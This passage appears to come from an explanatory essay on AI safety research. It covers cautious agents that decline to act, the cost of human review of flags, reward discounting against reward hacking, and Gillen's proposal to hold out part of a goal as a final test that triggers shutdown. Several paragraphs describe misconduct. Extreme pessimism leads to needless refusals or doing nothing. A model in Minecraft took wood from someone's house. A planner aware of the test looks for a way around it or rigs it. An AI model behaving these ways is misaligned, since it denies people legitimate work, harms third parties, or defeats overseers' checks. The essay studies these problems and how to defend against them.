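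The problem gets worse as goals become more novel, because fewer plans score well under every interpretation. Eventually the only acceptable plan may be to do nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study that found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. The agent also won't correct needless refusals on its own because, as Plaut notes in a related model, an agent that declines to act doesn't find out what acting would have earned.

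The time people need to review flags depends mostly on how long each question takes. In the earlier example with 10,000 goals, the detector raised 585 flags, most of them false alarms. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study took three to five seconds per comparison. Reviewing 585 flags would take 49 minutes at five seconds each, but 49 hours at five minutes each. This is a strong reason to ask the reviewer to choose between two concrete outcomes instead of sending them a whole case file. The reviewer may also answer too late, so Plaut recommends a safe fallback in the meantime. Doing nothing is often safe, though it would be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

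An agent that declines selectively can remain almost as helpful. Plaut reports an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving software tools. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not use an ensemble. It also had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not explain all of the improvement.

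Discounting uncertain rewards is a milder form of caution than declining. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble of value functions disagrees or when simulated annotators give different ratings. In grid worlds, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that the average error in the reward is limited by a function that rises with both kinds of disagreement:

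$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R^*(s,a)|\,\big]\;\le\; f(\sigma_m,\sigma_h)$$

Here *R̂* is the reward the agent receives, *R*\* is the true reward, σ_m measures disagreement among value functions, and σ_h measures disagreement among annotators. The assumption is useful only if the error is small whenever both disagreements are small. If the value functions and annotators all make the same mistake, this condition fails and the discount has no effect.

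Caution at one stage of training may even worsen reward hacking at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* first trained three versions of a language model on preference data, each with a different strength of penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. It then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and compared that score with accuracy on school maths problems. The measure of accumulated reward hacking was 31 with the weakest penalty, 43 with the middle one and 146 with the strongest.

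That is a weak warning, because three results would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. The measure also counts only the moments when the reward models' score had risen more than accuracy, relative to their starting values, and for most of training it had not. Most importantly, "conservative" here means staying close to earlier behaviour. The paper did not test the worst-case score or a penalty for disagreement, so it gives no direct reason to avoid either. It does show that engineers shouldn't assume a cautiously trained model will stay safe when they train it further.

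### Keeping part of the goal for a final test

In *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025), Gillen proposed a different check, based on the way machine-learning researchers test a model on data kept out of its training. People would describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give the planner only some of the descriptions and test its plan against the rest. If the plan failed this test, the agent would shut down and people would rework the goal.

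If someone asks for coffee, the planner's goal might be a hot cup on the desk in five minutes. The held-out conditions could be that nothing makes a loud noise, the building's energy use stays normal and the number of people in the house doesn't change. A commenter on the proposal mentions a language model that was asked to collect wood in Minecraft and took it from someone's house. A held-out condition that other players' buildings stay intact would have caught that.

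The main weakness, according to Gillen, is that a planner aware of the test will look for a way around it. The suggested remedy is to build the test into the agent's own goal, so that the agent pursues the stated goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. To find out which applies, the agent simulates a planner that believes its plan will go ahead without a test, then checks that plan against the held-out conditions. Gillen says the proposal depends on the assumption that the simulated planner can remain unaware of the test. As a backup, the agent would value shutting down more than carrying on, so that if it ever rigged the test, it would rig it to fail.

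Another objection in the comments is that a check that blocks bad surprises will also block good ones, since nobody expected either kind of plan. Gillen replies that the held-out conditions should include only things people really want, not guesses about what a solution will look like. For example, a quiet kitchen qualifies, but a requirement to use the kettle might be only a guess about the solution.

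Engineers could let the agent plan with some members of the reward ensemble and keep the others for the final check, so that the agent's search can't exploit the held-out members' particular errors. The check would still miss errors that all the members share. The engineers would also need new held-out members from time to time, because if they kept revising a goal until it passed the same check, they would be fitting the goal to that check.
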